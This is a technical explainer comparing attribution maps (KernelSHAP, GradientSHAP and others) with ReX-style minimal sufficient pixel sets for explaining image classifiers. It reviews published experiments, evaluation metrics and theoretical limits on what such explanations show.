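Bharti and colleagues tested the approach on a network that detects bleeding in brain CT scans, using 20 scans it had classified as positive. Exact search was infeasible, so they optimised a continuous mask over the pixels. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets cover one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, while the necessary sets include at least part of every area. Hiding one necessary set reduced the network's score to about 0.64, the same as for the average image used as the baseline.

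They also turned maps from GradientSHAP, integrated gradients and two other methods into sets by keeping all pixels above a cut-off. With a low cut-off, many of these sets were sufficient, but none of the four methods found necessary sets. A second test, on 100 photographs of smiling people, had a similar result. The sufficient sets covered only the smile, and the necessary ones also included dimples and eyes. The comparison favours the new method, which optimises the same gaps that the test measures, but it still shows that a GradientSHAP map can highlight enough pixels for a classification and leave out others that would also support it.

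## What have experiments on image classifiers found?

In the paper that describes ReX, Chockler and colleagues compared KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and ReX on the same images. ReX found much smaller sufficient sets than the other two, and KernelSHAP's were the largest. However, KernelSHAP's results look like those of a random pixel ranking, probably because of the software's default settings.

### Insertion and deletion scores

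An attribution map ranks pixels from most to least important. To test the ranking, researchers reveal or hide the pixels in that order and record the model's confidence in the original class:

- Insertion starts from the bare baseline and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels revealed. A good ranking makes the confidence rise early, so higher is better.
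- Deletion starts from the whole picture and hides the highest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking makes the confidence fall early, so lower is better.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both scores in 2018 together with RISE, a method that ranks pixels by running the model on randomly masked copies of the picture.

Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the model's confidence in the whole picture to make pictures with different confidences comparable. An insertion score can then exceed 1, because the model is sometimes more confident in a partly revealed picture than in the whole one.

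For the three-region picture, the Shapley values rank the regions A, B, C. Dividing the model's scores by 0.9, the score of the whole picture, gives these curves:

| Regions revealed or hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Deletion | 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.43 |

### Three classifiers and four datasets

Chockler and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large, and a vision transformer, ViT. They used four sets of pictures:

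- ImageNet: a small version of its validation set.
- VOC2012: photographs with outlines of the objects in them.
- ECSSD: complex pictures in which people have outlined the main object.
- Photobombing: ImageNet pictures to which the researchers added black patches that don't change the classification.

They ran every tool with its default settings, and took all of them except ReX and RISE from Captum's library. They then applied ReX's extraction step to every map, revealing pixels in order of rank until the original class returned. These are the average results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

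| Method | Extracted area | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.110 | 0.340 |
| GradCAM | 4.9% | 1.006 | 0.407 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.987 | 0.331 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.890 | 0.373 |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 0.761 | 0.127 |
| LRP | 27.5% | 0.597 | 0.357 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.647 | 0.098 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 0.534 | 0.177 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.255 | 0.265 |

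NoiseTunnel averages the integrated-gradients maps of several noisy copies of the image. LRP passes the model's output back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs.

The extracted areas for all twelve combinations of model and dataset show that the results depend heavily on the model:

| Model and dataset | KernelSHAP | GradientSHAP | LIME | GradCAM | ReX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
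| ResNet50, ImageNet | 66.9% | 28.6% | 6.5% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| ResNet50, VOC2012 | 77.4% | 38.9% | 11.2% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| ResNet50, ECSSD | 72.6% | 35.3% | 10.1% | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| ResNet50, Photobombing | 66.0% | 29.6% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| ViT, ImageNet | 54.8% | 38.7% | 22.5% | 62.8% | 16.9% |
| ViT, VOC2012 | 66.9% | 50.2% | 27.7% | 71.5% | 22.1% |
| ViT, ECSSD | 61.9% | 41.8% | 27.0% | 67.4% | 20.1% |
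| ViT, Photobombing | 51.7% | 37.3% | 17.5% | 60.3% | 14.0% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 43.6% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| ConvNeXt, VOC2012 | 57.4% | 22.7% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt, ECSSD | 56.2% | 24.3% | 8.5% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt, Photobombing | 38.3% | 13.4% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

ReX has the smallest area in every row. This is good evidence that it finds small sufficient sets, but ReX is designed to do that, whereas KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP aim to divide the score. Even exact Shapley values can produce a large extracted set, so the extracted area doesn't show how accurately either SHAP method estimates its own values.

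ReX's lead is smaller on insertion scores, which are a more independent test. ReX has the highest score in seven of the twelve combinations, and LIME has the highest in the other five, including all four with the ViT. The paper's discussion also lists GradCAM among the best tools for the ViT, although GradCAM extracts the largest areas of any method for that model on all four datasets.

Chockler and colleagues measured running times on a server with an Nvidia A40 graphics processor. GradCAM took almost no time to produce a map, the gradient-based methods took about 3 seconds, ReX and LIME about 4, and RISE about 10. They did not report a time for KernelSHAP. With extraction included, ReX took about 6 seconds and GradCAM about 4. Extraction takes longer for maps that need more pixels. On a 224 × 224 picture, 3.3% of the area is about 1,700 pixels and 28.6% is about 14,400.

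### KernelSHAP and a random ranking

Chockler and colleagues suggest that explaining images is "not a natural fit" for KernelSHAP. Its insertion and deletion scores point to a different explanation, because they are almost equal in every combination (insertion first, then deletion):

| | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.255, 0.265 | 0.354, 0.352 | 0.404, 0.406 |
| VOC2012 | 0.188, 0.194 | 0.258, 0.258 | 0.293, 0.292 |
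| ECSSD | 0.235, 0.237 | 0.321, 0.319 | 0.290, 0.298 |
| Photobombing | 0.253, 0.261 | 0.370, 0.367 | 0.468, 0.468 |

The largest difference is 0.01. For GradientSHAP, the insertion score is at least 0.42 higher than the deletion score in every combination.

A random ranking gives equal insertion and deletion scores on average, for any model and any picture. To see why, take the three-region picture and hide the regions in the order A, B, C. The model sees the whole picture, then B and C, then C, then the baseline. Revealing the regions in the order C, B, A produces the same four pictures in reverse. The deletion score of any order is therefore the insertion score of the reverse order:

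| Order | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| A, C, B | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| B, A, C | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| B, C, A | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| C, A, B | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| C, B, A | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In a random ranking, every order is as likely as its reverse, so the two averages must be equal. This argument holds only if both tests use the same baseline and step size. Chockler and colleagues say that both tests use a baseline value, but don't say explicitly that it is the same one.

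A ranking can have equal insertion and deletion scores without being random if a poor insertion score happens to match a good deletion score. This is unlikely to happen twelve times, especially as KernelSHAP's scores range from 0.19 to 0.47 and its insertion and deletion scores always rise and fall together.

The position of the extracted pixels provides a separate check. If pixels are chosen at random, the share that falls inside an object should be roughly the share of the picture that the object covers. It should therefore be about the same for every model. Chockler and colleagues measured how much of each extracted set was inside the outlined objects, and how much was outside the black patches. Subtracting the latter from 100% gives the share inside the patches:

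| Share of the extracted set | Method | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the object, VOC2012 | KernelSHAP | 16.4% | 16.9% | 16.8% |
| | GradientSHAP | 28.7% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Inside the object, ECSSD | KernelSHAP | 24.4% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| | GradientSHAP | 53.8% | 41.3% | 56.7% |
| Inside the black patch, Photobombing | KernelSHAP | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| | GradientSHAP | 14.7% | 12.0% | 15.0% |

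KernelSHAP's shares hardly change between three very different networks, while GradientSHAP's change a lot. This and the equal insertion and deletion scores are strong evidence that KernelSHAP's rankings contained almost no information about what the models used.

GradCAM's results for the ViT have the same pattern. Its sets have 17.3% of their pixels inside the objects on VOC2012, 24.9% on ECSSD, and 8.0% inside the black patches. Its insertion scores are only 0.03 to 0.06 higher than its deletion scores. GradCAM uses a network's final convolutional layer, which a vision transformer doesn't have, so the way the researchers applied it to the ViT may have caused these results.

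Overlap with the black patches is a questionable test of an explanation's quality. Chockler and colleagues expect a good explanation to avoid the patches, and ReX does so best, with 2.5% to 4.5% of its pixels inside them. But KernelSHAP's nearly random sets also avoid them better than GradientSHAP's do. If the patches often lie close to the object, a map that correctly concentrates on that area may include more of the patch than a random map would.

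The object outlines also give mixed evidence about ReX. With ResNet50, 64% of ReX's pixels are inside the object on VOC2012, compared with 32% of GradCAM's. On ECSSD, the figures are 62% for ReX and 67% for GradCAM. The paper doesn't explain why the results differ between the two datasets.

### The default settings

Captum's default of 25 runs is far too low for KernelSHAP when the user doesn't group the pixels. Chockler and colleagues say they used default settings but don't say whether they grouped the pixels for KernelSHAP, so it is only an inference that the defaults caused the random rankings.

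The mathematics supports this finding. The easiest case for KernelSHAP would be a classifier that simply added up a contribution from each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image, with no interactions between them. Even then, two of the 25 runs would only determine the total, leaving 23 to show how the contributions differ. If the regression software chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, the fitted values capture on average 23/150,527 of the variation in the correct values. The correlation between the fitted and correct values is then about 0.01, which is practically the same as for a random ranking. Interactions between pixels would add further error.

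LIME's results also suggest that KernelSHAP was not run on the same image regions as LIME. Captum's KernelSHAP reuses the library's LIME code, yet for ResNet50 on ImageNet, LIME's extracted area is 6.5% and KernelSHAP's is 66.9%. A difference this large would be hard to explain if both methods had used the same regions. Chockler and colleagues seem to have given LIME regions, since they write that it relies on a separate algorithm to divide the picture into superpixels and that many good algorithms exist for datasets like theirs.

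If the ranking was random pixel by pixel, ResNet50 needs on average 66.9% of a picture's pixels, scattered at random, to recognise it, compared with 54.8% for the ViT and 43.6% for ConvNeXt. The ViT would therefore need fewer random pixels than ResNet50, even though the sets that ReX finds for it are five times as large.

The comparison shows that KernelSHAP can be useless on images with default settings, but not that the method is unsuitable for images. A fair test would give LIME and KernelSHAP the same regions and enough runs for a stable estimate. Pihlgren and Främling's experiment came closer, and their variant of SHAP scored about as well as LIME.

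### GradientSHAP and the deletion score

GradientSHAP does much better than KernelSHAP in this comparison. It also has a smaller extracted area, a higher insertion score and a lower deletion score than integrated gradients in all twelve combinations. The reason is unclear, because GradientSHAP with a single baseline is only a random estimate of integrated gradients. Using several baselines could help, but the researchers don't say which baselines they supplied. More draws than Captum's default of five might also improve the results.

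GradientSHAP has the lowest deletion score in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception is ConvNeXt on Photobombing, where NoiseTunnel scores 0.208 and GradientSHAP 0.219. ReX's deletion scores are much higher. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, ReX scores 0.340 and GradientSHAP 0.098.

Chockler and colleagues argue that a high deletion score doesn't indicate a poor explanation. When a picture has several sufficient sets, hiding one leaves the others visible, so the classifier's confidence stays high. For the starfish photograph with four sufficient sets, ReX's map has a good insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32. The map for a bison photograph, which has only one area of high responsibility, has a deletion score of 0.10. They add that when a picture has several sufficient sets, a map can get a low deletion score only if it identifies one set and contains no information about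 the others, so that the remaining pixels disappear in a nearly random order.

The starfish example is a good reason not to compare deletion scores between different pictures. It doesn't explain why two methods get different scores on the same pictures, since the number of sufficient sets in a picture doesn't depend on the method. A map also doesn't need a random order to get a low score. It could rank a few essential pixels from each of the starfish's four sets at the top, and hiding those would quickly break all four. Maps do well on the deletion score when they find a small necessary set, whereas ReX searches for sufficient sets.

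KernelSHAP's results show another problem with the deletion score. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, its nearly random ranking scores 0.265, which is better than ReX, LIME, RISE, GradCAM and LRP. This is probably because hiding scattered pixels damages the whole picture, while hiding a compact area leaves the rest intact. Gradient-based maps are also scattered, so this effect may explain part of GradientSHAP's advantage. It can't explain all of it, because GradientSHAP's score of 0.098 is far below KernelSHAP's.

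Insertion scores and extracted areas are likely to have the opposite bias, favouring maps with compact areas of high importance, such as those from ReX, LIME and GradCAM. A few scattered pixels on a plain background look like noise, while a compact patch may show a recognisable part of the object. None of the three measures ranks the methods neutrally.

### One threshold for many pictures

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, also turned attribution maps into sufficient sets. They didn't run the classifier again for each new picture. They used conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold on one group of examples so that it holds for a chosen share of new ones:

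1. For each picture in a calibration set, find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are enough for the original class.
2. Choose a common threshold that is no higher than these individual thresholds for about 95% of the calibration pictures.
3. In each new picture, keep the pixels above the common threshold and replace the others with the mean colour.

They tried this with individual pixels and with superpixels. In the superpixel version, the set includes a whole superpixel if enough of its pixels are above the threshold. One variant, called Scaled Values, first adjusts every map to have the same mean and spread. The table gives its results for ResNet50 classifiers on six datasets. "Area" is the average share of the picture in the set, and "same class" is how often the set reproduced the original classification:

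| Dataset | KernelSHAP, area | KernelSHAP, same class | GradientSHAP, area | GradientSHAP, same class | FastSHAP, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 59.2% | 94.6% | 26.8% |
| Cards | 92.8% | 92.8% | 90.4% | – | 57.0% |
| Dogs and Cats | 95.7% | 95.8% | 30.8% | 90.1% | 28.3% |
| Imagenette | 95.0% | 95.5% | 38.4% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Flowers 102 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 87.3% | 91.4% | 90.0% |
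| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 95.3% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 91.0% | 54.7% |

The table omits one figure for Cards because the paper appears to have misprinted it. The values the paper lists there for the four methods other than KernelSHAP match FastSHAP's values at four different confidence levels.

KernelSHAP's sets had an average area of about 95%, but almost every set was either the whole picture or empty. On Animals 10, the average is 0.944 and the standard deviation is 0.230. This is the largest standard deviation possible for numbers between 0 and 1 with that average, √(0.944 × 0.056) = 0.230, and it occurs only when every number is either 0 or 1. The other datasets have the same pattern.

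This also explains why its two columns are nearly identical. The classifier always assigns the original class to the whole picture, and rarely assigns it to a blank picture when there are many classes. KernelSHAP came close to the 95% target without identifying any part of the picture as important.

Alkhatib and Lowry used superpixels to turn the maps into sets, but they don't say whether KernelSHAP used them too, or how many times it ran the classifier. Their study therefore doesn't show whether KernelSHAP works well with suitable regions. It is evidence against blaming Shapley values in general, because FastSHAP also estimates them and had the smallest sets of the three methods on every dataset except Flowers 102.

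Scattered pixels also made GradientSHAP's sets larger. On Imagenette, the sets covered 79.5% of the picture when the method selected individual pixels, 64.1% with superpixels, and 38.4% when the maps were also scaled. The classifier and the original GradientSHAP maps were the same in all three cases. These areas aren't directly comparable with those in the ReX study, where extraction stopped for each picture as soon as the classifier predicted the original class again. The GradientSHAP sets used a common threshold, which had to be low enough for nearly all the pictures.

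Alkhatib and Lowry state that their sets preserve the prediction with at least the chosen probability, but the measured rates were often lower. With individual pixels on Dogs and Cats, GradientSHAP's sets reproduced the class 78.7% of the time, against a target of 95%. The proof shows that the common threshold is usually low enough to include all the pixels that were sufficient at the image's own threshold. But a lower threshold also adds other pixels, which can change the class because image classifiers aren't monotonic. Using superpixels on this dataset raised the rate to 95.0% without scaling and 90.1% with it.

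## What can a user conclude from either kind of explanation?

Even an exact attribution map or a truly minimal sufficient set supports only limited conclusions about a model. A map doesn't generally predict what happens when a pixel gets slightly brighter, and a sufficient set doesn't establish that the model relied on those pixels when given the whole image. People still use explanations for such purposes, such as checking whether a classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

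### Attribution maps and small changes

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions help a user infer how a small change in one input affects the score. Their main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness (the attributions add up to the difference in score) and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions that each take a single input, each input gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

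Exact Shapley values with independent replacement have both properties. Integrated gradients averaged over baselines, which GradientSHAP estimates, also have them if the model is smooth enough.

The theorem also requires the baseline to sometimes lie outside the small range of changes that interests the user. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside this range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks can represent such functions if the chosen behaviour is also piecewise linear.

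A model with one pixel is enough to show the problem. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, and suppose that the pixel's value is 0.8 and the baseline is black. Four models have the following scores, with straight lines between them:

| Model | Score at 0 (baseline) | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 (picture) | Score at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
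| 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

By completeness, the attribution is the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Making the pixel slightly brighter raises the score in models 1 and 3 and lowers it in models 2 and 4, but the attribution is the same within each pair. An attribution of 0 therefore doesn't mean the model ignores the pixel, and a positive attribution doesn't mean a brighter pixel would raise the score. Adding separate contributions from other pixels to the score wouldn't remove this ambiguity because, by linearity, this pixel's attribution would stay the same.

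Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is always possible. For any behaviour near the picture and any number, the class contains a model with that behaviour and that attribution. Now take any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the score is rising or falling. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all rising models, that it answers "rising". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all falling models, that it answers "falling". The theorem states that

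specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1/2, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule could still work for most models. To study the average case, Bilodeau and colleagues used functions of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1. With a = 1 and n = 2, the slope at x = 1 is positive. But if the baseline is 0.87 or −0.87 with equal probability, the function's average value over the baseline is about 0.75, while f(1) = 0, so the attribution is about −0.75, which has the wrong sign. When a comes from a standard normal distribution, the signs of the attribution and the slope disagree at least 28% of the time under the conditions of their proof.

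One of those conditions, that the baselines average zero, is missing from the proposition itself, but the result depends on it. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.95, the signs disagree less than 1% of the time because the baseline is close to the input. The failure comes from using distant baselines to answer a question about small changes to the input.

The attributions in the table correctly measure the effect of replacing a pixel with the baseline, not the effect of slightly changing its brightness. In models 3 and 4, turning the pixel black would lower the score by exactly 0.5. When pixels interact, a Shapley value averages these replacement effects over coalitions.

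### Tests on trained networks

Training might favour networks simpler than the theorem's counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Three of the datasets consisted of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The researchers varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tested whether the attributions could predict if raising the input increased the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

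Shapley estimates and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results therefore don't show a weakness specific to Shapley values. They also concern single pixels, whereas KernelSHAP users normally explain whole regions. In addition, the Shapley estimates for images came from an approximation that hides groups of pixels.

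A gradient should predict how a model's output responds to a small enough change in the input, but how small depends on the model. Two models can have the same gradient at one point and behave quite differently a short distance away, so a user also needs to know how quickly the gradient can change.

### Which models can a single explanation narrow down?

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) turns this need for prior knowledge into a general definition. The user takes all the models they consider possible and keeps those that give the observed score for the picture, then discards any for which the explanation would have been different. The explanation is informative if the models left after this second step are less able to fit random data than those left after the first.

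Rademacher complexity measures how freely a group of models can fit different labels. Each of n random inputs is labeled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the measure is how well the best model in the group can match those labels on average. If an explanation doesn't reduce this number, the models consistent with it can still fit other inputs as freely as before.

Günther and colleagues proved results for several kinds of explanation. They assume exact calculations and bounded scores, and the Shapley results use independent replacement. An anchor's precision is the share of inputs satisfying its rule that get the same class as the original:

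| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradients are limited in size and change slowly |
| Shapley values | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth, with enough random inputs |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth, with enough random inputs |
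| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Even decision trees of any depth |

The Shapley result holds even though these values depend on the model's behaviour far from the picture. They depend on it only through the average score and through composites, which combine parts of the explained picture with parts of other inputs. A very deep tree can behave differently on composites than on ordinary inputs, so it can match the required Shapley values and still fit any random labels.

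A user can still learn something from an explanation that is "not informative". By efficiency, subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the picture's score gives the model's average score, which the user may not have known. The average doesn't count as informative for trees of unlimited depth, because it doesn't restrict the scores of any finite sample. Under the definition, an explanation is informative only if it helps to predict the model's behaviour on other inputs, which is more than a person may want from an explanation of one picture.

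Günther and colleagues consider their results applicable to images but don't study images specifically. Their proof for Shapley values doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes continuous inputs, where a random input almost never has exactly the same value as the explained one in any position. Digital images usually have only 256 levels per colour, and two photographs share many pixel values by chance. Günther and colleagues also leave open whether their results hold for integrated gradients, because these collect information along a long path and might behave differently from plain gradients.

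A developer could make an explanation informative by providing evidence that the model is simple in the relevant sense, such as a limit on how fast its gradients change. The explanation could instead cover a region of inputs. For example, a gradient becomes informative if the size of gradients is limited and the developer guarantees that they change slowly in a ball around the picture. Günther and colleagues doubt that, without such additions, these methods are suitable for audits or for fulfilling the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

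The paper's analysis doesn't cover minimal sufficient sets with one fixed baseline, but the same reasoning should apply. Such a set shows which class the model assigns to a finite number of masked pictures, and a flexible enough model can match all of these classes and still give any output on other pictures. A proof that the set remains sufficient over a range of replacements for the hidden pixels comes closer to a perfect anchor. Even then, the visible pixels would have to vary slightly, because under the paper's assumptions, inputs that match the picture exactly in some pixels have probability zero.

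### From the model to the subject of the picture

A correct map can also mislead a user who wants to learn about the object in the picture. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) points out that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship with the class but help a model by cancelling noise in other inputs.

Suppose a model predicts whether a fruit is ripe from its brightness. The fruit's pixel has a value of 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from its ripeness and 0.3 from the lighting. A pixel on the wall behind it has a value of 0.3, all from the lighting. The model subtracts the wall pixel's value from the fruit pixel's and correctly gets 0.5. With a black baseline, the attributions are 0.8 for the fruit and −0.3 for the wall. These attributions correctly show that the model uses the wall, but a user cannot conclude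 from them that the wall has anything to do with ripeness.

A map also doesn't show which property of a region matters. *Signal or noise?* (2026), a study of heart-rhythm recordings, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, where the model might respond to the wave's height, shape or timing. In a picture of a bird, a highlighted wing could matter for its colour, texture or outline. The same study retrained its networks with different random seeds and found a correlation of only 0.52 between their maps, although all the networks performed well. A map is therefore evidence about one trained model, and other models may solve the same task differently.

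### Sufficient sets that people can't recognise

Minimal sufficient sets can be meaningless to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. On average, less than 5% of a picture was enough for 99% confidence. For ImageNet, they used a faster version that hides pixels in batches, in an order based on gradients. Inception v3 needed about 9% of a picture for 90% confidence.

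Many of the pixels in the ImageNet sets were outside the object. The set for a pizza followed the edge of the plate and the table, the set for a panda included bamboo, and the set for a traffic light consisted of sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model assigns a class with high confidence based on pixels that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant.

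In one study, four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with only 5% of the pixels visible. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see whole pictures. The sample is small, but the gap between partial and whole pictures is very large. The study's neural networks classified the partial pictures about as accurately as whole ones.

This study tested whether people recognise the object, not whether the sets help them understand the model. The earlier test in which structured attention graphs helped students predict a model's scores is more relevant to understanding. However, it compared the graphs only with GradCAM and I-GOS maps, so it doesn't show how useful KernelSHAP or GradientSHAP maps would have been.

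### Different models, different sets

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare the sufficient sets of 15 models from five architectures. EVA is a kind of vision transformer designed for very large models. The table gives the range of average set sizes among the three models of each architecture, as a share of the picture, for 500 ImageNet pictures with known labels:

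| Architecture | All pictures | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% |

The differences between architectures are statistically significant, but whether a model is a ViT or a ResNet doesn't determine the size of its sufficient sets. In the earlier ReX comparison, the ViT needed about five times as much of an image as ResNet50. Here, two of the three ViTs need less than any of the ResNets, which are all larger versions of ResNet50. Training and preprocessing may matter as much as architecture.

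The sets also differ in position. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. For the best model of each architecture, the average overlap ranged from 0.14, between EVA and Inception, to 0.30, between ConvNeXt and ViT.

Low overlap doesn't prove that the models need different pixels, because a picture can have several sufficient sets and ReX may return a different one for each model. A better test is to run one model on the set found for another. Carter and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with the 5% of pixels that backward selection kept for one ResNet18. That network classified 94.8% of the reduced pictures correctly. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, classified 25.8% correctly, so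 these pixels were specific to the first network.

Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified pictures had larger sets, by 2.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between models, while Carter and colleagues found that they had smaller sets at every confidence threshold they tried. The studies used different models, pictures and search methods, and Kelly's sets only had to preserve the top class, whatever the model's confidence. Until someone tests both definitions on the same models, the size of a set is not a reliable warning that a classification is wrong.

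### Does the model use these pixels, or only react to the mask?

Heavily masked photographs look very unlike the training data, so a tiny sufficient set might only show how the network reacts to strange pictures. Kelly and colleagues accept that virtually all of ReX's masked pictures are unlike the training data. They suggest that models that need large sufficient sets cope less well with such pictures, and that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. Set size alone can't show whether a model copes well with masking or relies on a few pixels.

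Carter and colleagues defend the view that the pixels carry real information about the class. They trained new networks on pictures in which only the selected 5% of pixels were visible, and tested them on new pictures reduced in the same way. These networks had seen masked pictures throughout training, so the pictures were no longer strange to them:

| Network | Trained and tested on whole pictures | Trained and tested on the selected 5% | Trained and tested on a random 5% |
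|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The selected pixels contain enough information to predict the class, but some of this information may come from the selection itself. The original network selected the pixels in both the training and test pictures, using each whole picture to find the pixels that best supported its own prediction. If it tended to select pixels at the top for ships and at the bottom for dogs, a new network could learn to predict the class from the positions alone. The positions of random pixels don't depend on the class, so comparing the selected pixels with random ones can't rule this out.

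In another experiment by Carter and colleagues, networks trained and tested with a random 20% of pixels missing needed larger sufficient sets. The researchers suggest that the missing pixels disrupt misleading patterns. Another possible explanation is that training on incomplete images changed how the networks respond to masks.

A sufficient set proves that the model can predict the class from those pixels when the baseline replaces the rest. It doesn't prove that the model reached the class in the same way when the whole image was visible. For the traffic light, a user could replace the sky in the full photograph with a different background. If the predicted class changes, the model depends on the sky; if it doesn't, the sky may be sufficient but not necessary. The same objection applies to KernelSHAP, since it also runs the model on masked images.

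### Direct tests

Users who know exactly what they want to find out can often test it by running the model a few more times. The three-region picture shows how. Suppose that A is the dog, B and C are the background, and the model returns "dog" at a score of 0.5 or more:

| Question | Relevant explanation | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Did the dog raise the score in this picture? | Shapley value, but only as an average over coalitions | Hide A: the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so it did |
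| Does the class survive without the background? | Sufficient set | Hide B and C: the score is 0.6, so it does |
| Does the model need the dog? | Necessary set | Hide A: the score is still 0.6, so it doesn't |
| Would brightening the dog slightly raise the score? | Gradient, for a small enough change | Brighten A and run the model again |

The second and third tests together show that the dog and the background are each enough for the model's prediction. A user who ran only the second might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the background. The tests that hide regions are worth repeating with several kinds of replacement pixels, since a result that holds only for grey pixels may be caused by the grey itself.

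For small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs a direct test needs. Suppose that the score changes by at most L for each unit of change in a pixel, and that somewhere within a range δ it changes by at least ε. According to their theorem, n runs at random values detect this with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% range and a 1% change in score, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together, and the researchers estimate about 20,000 runs for ten pixels. A user can avoid most of these runs by testing one specific change, such as removing a watermark, instead of searching every combination of pixel values.

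A SHAP map or a minimal sufficient set for one X-ray cannot establish that a classifier relies on watermarks in general. To test this, a user can remove the watermark from many images that have one, add it to many that don't, and count how often the classification changes.
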